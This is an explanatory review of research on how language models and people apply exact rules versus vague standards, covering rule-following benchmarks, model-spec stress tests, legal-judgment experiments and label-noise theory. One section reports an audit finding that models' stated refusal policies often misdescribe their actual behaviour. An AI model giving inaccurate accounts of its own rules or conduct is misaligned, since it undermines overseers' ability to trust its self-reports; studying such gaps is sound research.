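Access to tools hasn't solved the problem for models from 2026. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 240 problems in which the facts were spread over several files. The models could search the files and run code. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 60% even with a verified list of the rules it needed, and 55% when it had to find them in the original documents. Difficulty finding the rules therefore explains only a small part of its errors.

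The scores depended heavily on the subject. With the rules supplied, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92% on tax, which leaves little room for improvement on that part of the benchmark. No model scored above 32% on PostgreSQL, a database system. The number of rules can't explain much of this difference, because the average tax problem involves 12 rules and the average database problem 14. Models are also improving fast on some subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 37% on tax with the rules supplied, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 82%.

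Yuan and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to write the problems, which human experts then checked, but they didn't test GPT-6 Astra on them. A stronger model than those they tested might therefore score well above 60%.

Exceptions cause particular trouble even when models don't have to learn them from labels. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), models that had to work with 200 complex rules scored consistently low when an exception determined whether a rule applied. But *RuleWeaver* tested the models with their reasoning modes turned off where possible, and a model that reasons at length might notice more exceptions.

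### Agents that follow a company's policy

Customer-service benchmarks test whether models can follow a policy while dealing with a customer. In τ²-bench, an agent reads the policy of an airline, a shop or a phone company, talks to a simulated customer, and can change database records. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent must refuse requests that violate the policy and carry out others correctly. It passes if the final database is right and its conduct satisfies certain written conditions.

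An exact scoring method can give wrong results if its answer key contains errors. *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that the latest release of τ²-bench includes more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. Before those fixes, an agent that followed the policy correctly could have failed some tasks.

Checking only the final database can also miss violations. Suppose a shop's agent must get a customer's explicit confirmation before it processes a return. An agent that skips this step leaves the same database record as one that asks first. *CXBench* (2026) therefore scores the process separately from the outcome. Programs check exact requirements, such as the order of the steps, and a language model judges requirements that depend on the meaning of the conversation. A single written policy can require both kinds of scoring.

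### A dollar threshold and a multi-factor test

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks, offers a rough comparison between a threshold rule and a standard that both concern whether an American court can hear a case. Under the threshold rule, a federal court has diversity jurisdiction over a dispute under state law if the plaintiffs and defendants come from different states and the amount in dispute exceeds $75,000. In one example from *Chain of Logic* (2024), James sues Lucas for $64,000, and both are from Arizona. To see that the claim fails both conditions, a model only needs to compare two states and two numbers.

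Personal jurisdiction depends on looser criteria. A state's courts can hear a claim against someone who lives elsewhere if that person has "sufficient contacts" with the state and the claim arises from those contacts. In the example, Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in California, Oregon and Washington. He has a car crash in Oregon on his way to a repair in Washington, and the other driver sues him in Oregon. He clearly does business in Oregon, but the court has to decide whether a claim over a crash on the way to a job in another state arises from that business.

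The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to vagueness. A program generated the diversity cases from templates, so they resemble one another much more than real disputes do. The six diversity tasks vary the number of parties and claims, which adds steps to applying the rule. The short statement of the rule also leaves out whether to add claims together, which matters if one person brings two claims for $40,000 each. Under American law, a plaintiff can usually combine claims against a single defendant, but two plaintiffs with separate claims usually can't combine theirs.

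The small number of cases also limits what the scores can show. In the early version, *LegalBench* (2022), each diversity task had 100 test cases and the personal-jurisdiction task had 50. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on both kinds of task, its scores could still differ by as much as ten points by chance. General text also contains many discussions of personal jurisdiction, which may help a model apply that standard, just as Nay expects a history of court decisions to help with the word "fiduciary".

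### Principles that conflict

AI developers also write open-ended norms for their own models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers at Anthropic, looked for cases in which such norms conflict or give too little guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write a user request that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph stating that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. This request sets helpfulness against honesty, because following the instruction would make the answer misleading.

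The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values. This produced over 410,000 requests, and the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

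These counts don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Divergence also doesn't prove that a model broke a norm. The twelve models come from four companies with different aims, and a vague specification may permit several answers. In one case, OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested other means of self-defence, but all the answers were judged compliant.

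Zhang and colleagues tested compliance more directly by checking five OpenAI models' responses against the company's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses by majority vote. In a random sample of requests, all five models complied 76% of the time. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed most, the rate fell to 18%.

The judges often disagreed as well. Claude flagged 48% of 5,000 responses as problematic, o3 36%, and Gemini 37%. Claude and o3 reached the same verdict on 68% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72%, and o3 and Gemini on 77%. Judges flagging at random at these rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42.

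Most of the disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. Claude judged that leaving out established theories violated the specification's requirement of factual accuracy, but o3 judged that the response complied because nothing in it was false. The researchers read such cases and concluded that people could differ on them too, but they didn't measure how often people agreed with each other.

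### How much is left to the annotator

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied people's judgments under broad principles. It used two datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had compared pairs of chatbot responses and chosen the better or safer one. GPT-4o then judged which response in each pair better satisfied each of 21 principles, or whether neither did.

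For each pair of responses, the principles agree if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They are indifferent if none favours either, and they conflict if two of them favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor", but "See a doctor" better satisfies a principle about referring people to experts. Only 15–20% of the pairs involved a conflict.

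When the principles agreed on which response was better, people still chose the other one 29% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14% of the time in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotators didn't use the 21 principles, which the researchers took from a separate project. Some annotators may have had good reasons that the principles didn't cover.

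The agreement among principles also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted them. When GPT-4o chose the better response in each pair, it went against that agreement less than 1% of the time, which is expected because it was being compared with its own interpretation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it 9% of the time on Anthropic's dataset and 7% on the other. Some of the people's apparent errors may therefore be cases where GPT-4o misinterpreted the principles.

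Developers train reward models on people's choices, then use them to score a chatbot's responses during its own training. These models' scores went against the principles 21–23% of the time on Anthropic's dataset and 13–18% on Peking University's, fairly close to the human rates. Learning from labels can apparently reproduce how often people depart from a list of principles, although the models and the people may have departed from it on different pairs.

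Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles may conflict less often but also apply to fewer cases, leaving more pairs of responses with no principle favouring either one. An annotator would still have to choose between them, with even less guidance.

### Rules that models state for themselves

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their policies on 45 categories of harmful request. A judge model sorted the policies by type. An absolute rule requires refusal without exception. A conditional rule allows specific exceptions, such as requests with an educational purpose. A framing-sensitive rule, which the paper calls adaptive, also lets the answer depend on how the user presents the request, for instance as fiction. The audit then compared the policies with the models' actual responses, using 47,496 observations.

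The table shows how often behaviour matched the stated rule, with the number of categories in brackets.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Framing-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% (9) | 32% (4) | 64% (32) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26% (34) | 12% (4) | 54% (7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% (36) | 18% (5) | 61% (4) |
| o4-mini | 78% (20) | 78% (9) | 100% (3) |

Models did not follow absolute rules much more often than conditional ones, and the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. All four models did best on their framing-sensitive rules, which seem the least exact. o4-mini gave no usable policy for 13 categories, with answers such as "I'm sorry, but I can't share that."

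But the scoring may explain much of this pattern. All three types of rule predicted refusal on the harmful prompts, so a match usually meant only that the model refused. Models refused the 450 original prompts much more often than the 9,000 reworded versions. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals and 23% of the rewordings. The audit excluded prompts for which a rule made no clear prediction. If it excluded many rewordings for framing-sensitive rules, those rules would be tested mostly on the originals, and GPT-4.1's 64% would be close to its refusal rate on them.

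An absolute rule also isn't the same as a bright-line rule. A rule to refuse every request for hate speech has no exceptions, but someone still has to decide what counts as hate speech. A model's stated rule can also misdescribe its behavior. DeepSeek claimed that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Nobody had given it that rule to follow, and its developers may never have trained it to refuse such requests. The audit asked for precise, testable criteria, which may have led DeepSeek to state a stricter policy than it had.

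The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four models under evaluation, although Mittal states that it was external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, assigned the same rule type in 87% of cases, and most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini. The sorting by rule type is therefore fairly reliable for the other three models, but the scores are weak evidence of how well they would follow a bright-line rule in a prompt.

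### Programs and judges as answer keys

Scores for exact rules and vague standards in these tests aren't directly comparable. A program can usually check whether a model has calculated a baggage fee correctly, and a model that never makes a mistake can score 100%. Under a vague standard, the highest possible score depends on the judges. Claude and o3 gave different verdicts on about 32% of the responses in the stress test. A third judge giving yes-or-no verdicts would agree with exactly one of them on each of those responses, so its average agreement with the two could not exceed 84%. It could agree with one of them on every response, but only by adopting that judge's interpretation.

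Benchmark designers also largely decide how difficult the cases are. The RuleArena team made its baggage problems harder by adding bags, while Zhang and colleagues made their test cases harder by looking for conflicts between values. A test with one bag and extreme value conflicts would make exact rules look easy to apply, while a test with many bags and blatant insults would make them look hard.

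Letting a model pass calculations to other software can fix execution errors, but not interpretation errors. With this method, GPT-OSS made no mistakes on 300 baggage problems. Its score on the workplace policy barely changed, because it still had to make the judgment itself when it extracted the facts.

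## What happens when the same legal case is decided under a rule and under a standard?

Differences among American states make it possible to change the legal norm in a case while keeping the facts the same. When people from one state have an accident in another, a court must first choose which state's law to apply. Wyoming follows a traditional bright-line rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, weighing where the injury happened, where the parties live, and what purposes each state's law serves. Researchers can therefore give two judges the same file and tell one that the court is in Wyoming and the other that it is in South Dakota. The jurisdiction tasks in LegalBench, by contrast, change the facts along with the norm.

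Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, ran this experiment with 61 US federal judges. In the case, which Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* summarises, a passenger is hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The accident happens in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both friends live in the other state. The choice of law matters because one state's law appears to cap the damages. The experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which should make no legal difference. Combining the two locations, the two kinds of sympathetic party, and the rule or standard gave eight versions of the case. Each judge decided one version, with realistic materials and 50 minutes.

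The rule and the standard call for opposite results here. The rule selects the state where the accident happened. The standard, on the usual reading, selects the state where both friends live, since the accident happened in the other state largely by chance. A judge who ignores the forum will therefore be right about half the time.

In the published abstract, Klerman and Spamann report "at best weak evidence" that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard, and no effect of sympathy. In a 2021 draft, they had claimed "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more, but also wrote that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In their summary, which Lutzi (2023) published as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* on the blog Conflict of Laws, they write that decisions under the rule were less predictable than they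 had expected, and that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to reach the result the rule would have produced.

That last finding makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of judges choose the law of the accident state, whichever forum they sit in. Then 60% of decisions will be correct under the rule and 40% under the standard. The rule will seem to constrain judges more, even though neither norm affected them.

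To separate the two effects, let a be the share of judges who choose the accident state's law under the rule, and b the share who do so under the standard. The judges' accuracy is a under the rule and 1 − b under the standard. The rule's apparent advantage is the difference, a + b − 1, while the influence of the legal norm on the judges' choices is a − b. If equal numbers of judges apply each norm, their overall accuracy is ½ + (a − b)/2.

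Press accounts of a later comparison with GPT-5 put the judges' overall accuracy at 52%. If that figure counts correct choices of law, a − b is only about 0.04, meaning that judges were about four percentage points more likely to apply the law of the accident state when the case was moved from South Dakota to Wyoming. With about 30 judges under each norm, chance alone could shift this difference by 25 points in either direction, so the law may have had a moderate influence that the experiment was too small to detect.

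Even so, the judges' low accuracy under the rule is surprising. Anyone can check where an accident happened, so two judges should nearly always agree about it. Some judges may have made mistakes. Others may have found a way around the rule, which gives a clear answer only if the judge accepts that it applies. American courts have sometimes classified limits on damages as procedure, and a court follows its own state's law on procedure.

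### A model with a perfect score

In *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave the same case to GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct outcome every time, under both the rule and the standard, but some other models departed from the law. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

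Measured against the law, GPT-5 scored 100% under both the rule and the standard, so it showed no advantage for bright-line rules. But with perfect scores on both, the test can't show which is harder for it.

The result is different when GPT-5 is measured against the judges, because it always gives the legal answer and so differs from a judge whenever that judge departs from the law. The judges were right 52% of the time overall, with an insignificant advantage for the rule. This implies that they were right roughly 52% to 65% of the time under the rule and 40% to 52% under the standard. The table uses invented figures within those ranges, 60% for the rule and 44% for the standard.

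| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 differs from the law | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 differs from a single judge | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5 differs from the majority of judges | 0% | 100% |
| Two judges agree with each other | 52% | 51% |

GPT-5 behaves identically in every row, but the gap between it and individual judges is somewhat wider under the standard than under the rule. The gap between GPT-5 and the majority goes from zero under the rule to total under the standard, because a small majority of judges under the standard prefer the law of the accident state. Under either norm, the judges agree with one another about as often as coin tosses would, so the bottom row doesn't support the idea that GPT-5 has more trouble with the standard because people find it less clear.

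The case is also a doubtful test of a vague standard. "Most significant relationship" is open-ended in general, but a case in which two friends from the same state have an accident in another is a textbook application of it. Courts have decided many such cases, and the accumulated decisions can turn a standard into something close to a rule, as Sheppard said of snowy sidewalks. GPT-5 may have learned that rule and applied it without weighing anything. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the experiment, which was public years before the model's release.

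However, the standard may not dictate a single answer in this case. The *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, the treatise from which the standard comes, applies the law of the place of injury in personal-injury cases unless another state has a more significant relationship to the issue. A judge who thinks that the friends' shared home does not justify an exception has arguably applied the standard, even though the experiment counts the decision as an error. Posner and Saran concede that a judge who departs from their answer under the standard may be using the discretion it allows.

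The perfect score is little evidence about vagueness, whether the case is plain or open. The standard isn't vague when applied to a plain case, and an open case has no single correct answer, so GPT-5's 100% would measure how consistently it shares the researchers' reading. A better test would include cases in which the factors are more evenly balanced. For example, the friends might live in different states, or the driver might have moved from one state to the other a month before the accident. Researchers could then see whether GPT-5's answers begin to vary in the same cases as careful lawyers' answers.

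### Law without equity

An earlier experiment suggests that the behaviour seen in GPT-5 also occurs outside choice of law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. Versions of the case differed in the precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant was. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

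Law students had also taken part in the original experiment, and GPT-4o's decisions resembled theirs but differed greatly from the judges'. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts an April 2026 lecture in which Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. He argued that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons that judges publish, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions.

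A model with this habit could differ most from people on bright-line rules that give a harsh result. In Raban's Michigan insurance case, the one-year limit is clearly worded, so a model told to follow the law would probably apply it as written, while some people given the same instruction would look for a way to let the policyholder recover.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) supports this possibility. In six experiments, laypeople, legal professionals (including judges), and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) made a total of about 50,000 decisions on short case descriptions. The people balanced the legal rule against the justice of the result. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their stated reasons. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

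The models had no difficulty acting on a standard as vague as "decide according to justice." Their decisions differed from people's because the models applied one norm at a time. Testing a model separately on a rule and on a standard could miss this failure, which appears only when both apply to the same case.

Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them less rigid, though still much more rigid than people. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. The models can apparently predict some of the ways judges depart from the letter of the law, but they make little use of this when asked to decide a case themselves. Part of the gap may therefore come from how a model interprets its task. Prompting a model to "apply this policy" could produce a different gap from prompting it to "predict what our moderators would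 do", even on the same posts.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This is less informative than it sounds, because a thousand answers from one model are more like a thousand answers from one person than like one answer from each of a thousand people. Different models can each be very consistent and still disagree with each other. For example, some economists and lawyers hold that a company may break a contract if it can pay the other side's losses and still come out ahead, while others hold that a promise binds regardless. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

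These figures concern advice, where the law leaves the client a choice, so neither model has broken a norm. But they show that two models can answer an open question differently, each so consistently that asking the same model repeatedly would reveal almost no uncertainty.

### Which facts make conduct unreasonable?

The strongest evidence that language models can pick up a vague standard comes from Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025). Arbel repeated three published experiments on laypeople's judgments, with models in place of the participants. This tests more than asking a model to define "reasonable", which would show only that it had read legal definitions. Each model session starts with no memory of the others, so a researcher can change one fact in a story, run both versions many times, and attribute a difference in the average answer to that fact.

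In the first experiment, law professor Christopher Jaeger had people read four stories about accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. He varied how common the precaution was and how much it cost. Participants said whether the person had been negligent and how confident they were in that answer, and Jaeger combined the two responses into a 21-point score.

The two facts correspond to rival accounts of reasonable care. On the economic account, associated with Judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent if

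B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. If a $50 handrail would prevent a 1% chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss is $100, and the owner should install it. At $500, the owner needn't. On the social account, what matters is whether other owners install handrails.

The judgments of Jaeger's participants fit the social account. They rated people about 5 points more negligent for skipping a common precaution than for skipping a rare one, while the precaution's cost made no significant difference. Arbel tested twelve models, each with 117 invented personas whose ages, incomes, politics and personalities roughly matched the US population. Each model responded to four stories per persona, giving 5,616 responses in total, of which 5,595 were usable. Most models also gave higher negligence ratings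 when the precaution was common, though for some the difference was not statistically significant. Cost again had no significant effect.

Arbel finds this striking because legal textbooks emphasise cost, so a model that had only learned from them should have responded to the price of the handrail. But American courts also treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a model could have learned the importance of custom from legal texts. The lack of a significant cost effect is also weak evidence, because the models responded less than people to custom as well. A model that barely responds to anything in a story won't respond significantly to cost either.

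The models reacted less than people did, by an amount that depended on the prompt. With personas, the model closest to people raised its ratings by 2.6 points, about half the human shift. Without personas, the closest model raised its ratings by 4.6 points. On average, though, personas increased the effect of custom across the models, from 0.6 to 0.91. If those figures are points on the same scale, the average model moved less than a fifth as far as people did, even with a persona. Arbel concludes that models can identify which facts matter to people but may give them the wrong weight.

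Applying a vague standard mostly means weighing facts, so giving a fact the wrong weight can be a serious error. A model that takes custom into account, but gives it half the weight humans do, will go wrong in exactly the cases where custom and the other facts support opposite outcomes.

The second experiment came from a study of fine print by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers. A seller tells a customer that a charge will not apply, but the fine print allows it, and the customer later discovers a $2.99 charge. The participants, 56 laypeople and 55 people with legal training, rated whether the customer had consented, whether the charge was fair, and whether a court would enforce it. Laypeople tended to think the fine print more binding than the legally trained participants did.

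Arbel counted a model as close to laypeople if its average rating fell within one standard deviation of theirs. Most of the twelve models met this test on enforcement, half on fairness, and about four on consent. Some of the others were closer to the lawyers, and on fairness three were close to neither group. Mistral Medium, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro did consistently well.

However, the test is lenient. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of individual respondents fall within one standard deviation of the average, which is all the test requires of a model. A model could pass even if its average rating matched that of a person who finds the charge fairer than five out of six people do. Arbel also applied equivalence tests, which check whether two averages are close enough to treat as the same, and the best models passed. But these models had already come closest among the twelve,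 so some of their success could be luck.

The third experiment, also by Sommers, tested a less obvious pattern in how people judge consent. A shopper buys something to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, and the shopper receives a camera instead of a toy bicycle. In the other, the clerk lies about whether the purchase earns points. People think the lie about points matters more to the shopper, yet they also think the shopper consented more when the lie was about points.

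The assumption that people consent less when a lie matters more to them would hardly produce this combination. Arbel regards it as a sign that some models share the lay concept of consent, but few models produced it. He tested nine and included only the three best performers in the main comparison. One of these, GPT-4 Turbo, rated consent lower for the lie about points, which leaves two that reproduced the whole pattern. If all nine models' answers went in a random direction on both questions, about two models would match people on both. Arbel calls the results exploratory because he compared so many models. His models are also now old, and newer ones might do better, though they are more likely to have been trained on the original studies.

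### Matching averages and matching verdicts

A model could match people perfectly in an experiment like Jaeger's and still decide individual cases differently. People might, by majority vote, find negligence in 70 of 100 accidents where the precaution was common and in 40 of 100 where it was rare. If a model also found negligence in 70 and 40, custom would have the same average effect on its verdicts, even if the accidents were not the same ones.

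The model might have chosen the same 110 accidents as the people, and so agree with the majority every time. Or it might have chosen cases within each group independently of the people's choices. It would then agree on 58% of the first group (0.7² + 0.3²) and 52% of the second (0.4² + 0.6²), or 55% overall, which is not much better than a coin flip. If the two sets of verdicts overlap as little as possible, people and model agree on only 40 accidents in the first group and 20 in the second, or 30% overall. A comparison of average effects would show the model matching people equally well in all three scenarios.

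The reverse can happen too. Jaeger's score runs from a confident finding of no negligence to a confident finding of negligence, so the verdict changes only at the midpoint. Suppose people move from 2 points above the midpoint to 7 above, while a model moves from 4 above to 6.6 above. The model reacts about half as much as people do but reaches the same verdict as they do in both versions of the case. If people instead move from 2 points below the midpoint to 3 above, and the model moves from 4 below to 1.4 below, the difference in reaction is the same, but they reach opposite verdicts when the precaution is common.

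Studies of this kind can therefore show that a model responds to some of the same facts as people. To measure how far a model differs from people in applying "reasonable", researchers would need to collect verdicts from several people on each of many different accidents and compare the model's verdict with theirs case by case. They would also need to have the same accidents judged under a bright-line rule, such as a safety code that requires a handrail on any staircase with more than four steps. Arbel's experiments varied the facts under a standard, while *Silicon Formalism* varied the norm but used a single routine case.

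## Do errors cluster near the boundary because the labels there are noisiest?

Raters probably make most of their mistakes near the decision boundary, but the evidence that those mistakes cause the models' errors is much weaker, partly because models that never trained on the raters' labels have trouble with the same cases. People who train classifiers usually expect errors to cluster near the boundary because of label noise. They reason that raters disagree most about borderline cases, so the training labels there are the least reliable, and a model trained on them learns the raters' mistakes. If this explanation is right, bright-line rules are easier to learn because they leave fewer cases for raters to get wrong.

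### How raters' mistakes gather at a cutoff

Suppose every post has some severity x, and the norm forbids posts whose severity exceeds a cutoff c. A rater perceives the severity with a random error and flags the post if the perceived severity is above c. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the label probability is

η(x) = Φ((x − c)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The table shows how often the label is wrong at different distances from the cutoff.

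| Distance from the cutoff | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 23% | 17% |
| 1σ | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| 2σ | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Adding raters quickly removes mistakes on posts some way from the cutoff, but right next to it even a large panel splits almost evenly.

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10, every value is equally common, the cutoff is 5 and σ is 1. A rater mislabels about 8% of posts, and about four-fifths of those mistakes fall between 4 and 6. If the forum explains more clearly what it means by "spammy" and σ drops to 0.25, a rater mislabels 2% of posts, and four-fifths of the mistakes fall between 4.75 and 5.25. A clearer norm narrows the noisy band without removing it. In Tsybakov's condition, it lowers the constant C but leaves the margin exponent at 1.

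Even a limit on links produces noisy labels near the boundary if raters estimate the number of links at a glance. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 links and the cutoff is midway between five and six, they mislabel 16% of posts with six links but only about 0.1% of posts with seven.

Raters can also disagree because some are stricter than others. If perception varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 and the raters' personal cutoffs vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, the combined σ is √(0.36 + 0.64), or 1. Getting everyone to use the same cutoff would reduce it to 0.6. Differences in strictness are systematic, so a model can learn them. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) cites evidence that one annotator's biases are sometimes systematic enough for a model to learn, and that the model then does badly on another annotator's labels.

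All of this assumes that a correct cutoff exists. A link limit has one because the policy's author chose it. For "spammy", the cutoff c may just be the point at which half the raters would flag a post. If so, raters who disagree with the majority aren't wrong, and their labels count as noise only because someone decided to treat the majority as right.

### What noise near the boundary does to a learner

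The simplest formal model of label noise flips every label with the same probability, however clear the case. Noise that fades with distance from the boundary is worse for locating a single cutoff, as the comparison between careless raters and "spammy" raters showed, because it affects the cases that show where the boundary is. But a learner usually has to discover which features matter as well as where to put the cutoff, and uniform noise can be worse for that task.

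In *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026) study classifiers that compare a weighted sum of a case's features with a cutoff. They focus on boundaries that leave one class very rare, as violations are on most forums. One of their noise models, probit noise, is the same as the rater model above, in which a label at distance u from the boundary is wrong with probability Φ(−u/σ).

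Their method finds the weights by simply averaging the features of the cases with the rarer label. Violations differ from ordinary posts mainly in the features that matter, so those features stand out in the average while the others cancel out.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are violations and raters mislabel each post with probability 5%. They flag 950 of the violations and 4,950 innocent posts, so 84% of the flagged posts are a nearly random sample of ordinary ones, and the average flagged post is a poor guide to what violations look like. If the raters' mistakes fall near the boundary instead, most of the innocent posts they flag are near-violations, which have much the same features as real violations, so training on them moves the learner towards the right weights.

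Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if noise fades with distance from the boundary, about d/p labels are enough to find the weights, where d is the number of features and p is the share of violations. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the same rate as with perfect labels. Under flat noise, the best efficient method they know of needs on the order of d/p² labels when the target error is about as small as p, which is a hundred times as many if 1% of posts are violations. The learner still needs a separate set of labels to place the cutoff, but their number doesn't grow with d.

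These theorems show that noisy labels near the boundary need not do much harm, but they cover only bell-shaped data and a straight boundary, and the paper doesn't test them on human raters. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, allow any amount of noise near the boundary, as long as labels on clear cases are mostly right. Their method trains a network, changes the labels that conflict with the network's most confident predictions, and retrains it. It repeats these steps, gradually lowering the confidence required to change a label. They prove that, with unlimited data and some assumptions about the network, the trained network matches the best classifier on nearly all cases.

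Borderline labels can also cause a model to misjudge easy cases. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov define hard case bias as the share of easy test cases that a model gets wrong because of hard cases in its training data. They assume that all annotators agree on easy cases, while each annotator in effect flips a coin on a hard case.

Suppose a learner has 10,000 training cases, of which 1,500 are hard, and picks the boundary with the fewest training errors. In the worst arrangement, all the hard cases lie in a narrow band slightly to one side of the true boundary, with a few easy cases between the boundary and the band. Each hard case is equally likely to get either label, so one label can outnumber the other by about 77, which is two standard deviations. If there are fewer than 77 easy cases in between, the learner can reduce its training errors by moving its boundary to the far side of the band,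 but it then gets all of those easy cases wrong. They make up at most 0.9% of all easy cases, and this share shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number N of training cases grows.

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov also analyse an older algorithm that can do worse, the voted perceptron, which shifts the boundary after every training mistake. If the hard cases lie far out on one side, their random labels keep pulling the boundary towards them, and in a simplified version of the algorithm, more data doesn't reduce the damage. This arrangement is contrived, and it requires cases that divide people to lie far from the boundary in the features the model uses, so human disagreement is not the same as closeness to a model's boundary.

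### The same pattern without the training labels

If noisy training labels cause the errors near the boundary, a model that never saw those labels shouldn't make them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide a way to test this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no category and 100 random texts from each of 14 published political-science studies. The categories included whether a text is about taxes and whether it uses emotive rhetoric. The three, all doctoral students, independently labelled every text using a written codebook. They then gave the same codebook to 13 language models, without training them on any of the labels.

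To separate clear texts from ambiguous ones, they set one person's labels aside and checked whether the other two agreed. They then compared each model's labels with the ones they had set aside, and repeated this for all three people. The table gives averages across the models, separately for the seven studies in which the three people agreed more (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.4) and the seven in which they agreed less.

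| | More reliable studies | Less reliable studies |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the third person, clear texts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Model agrees with the third person, ambiguous texts | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Two models disagree, people unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Two models disagree, people split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that answer yes. It is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models give different answers.

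Much of the fall from 0.89 to 0.66 may come from the human labels rather than from more model errors. Three people who disagree about a yes-or-no question always split two to one, so 0.66 means that on split texts the models matched the majority label about two-thirds of the time. With only three people, the majority may easily be wrong.

A perfect model would show a similar drop. In the earlier "spammy" example, the model that always gives the majority label would match the third rater's label on 88% of the posts where the other two raters agree, but on only 71% of those where they disagree. The model makes no mistakes in either group, so the whole drop comes from the third rater.

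The disagreement among models is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's label being right. Two models were about three times as likely to disagree on a text that had split the people as on one that hadn't. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts each, half from those the models had agreed on most and half from those they had agreed on least. Disagreement among the crowd workers, on the same Gini measure, was 14 percentage points higher on the texts the models had agreed on least.

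The researchers also rewrote the codebook for one study, on references to an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, as the rater model would predict if the new codebook reduced σ. The people were labelling the same texts a second time, which may have helped. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the people, with several reaching alphas between 0.54 and 0.64. Nobody had retrained the models, so cleaner training labels cannot explain their improvement. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer codebook.

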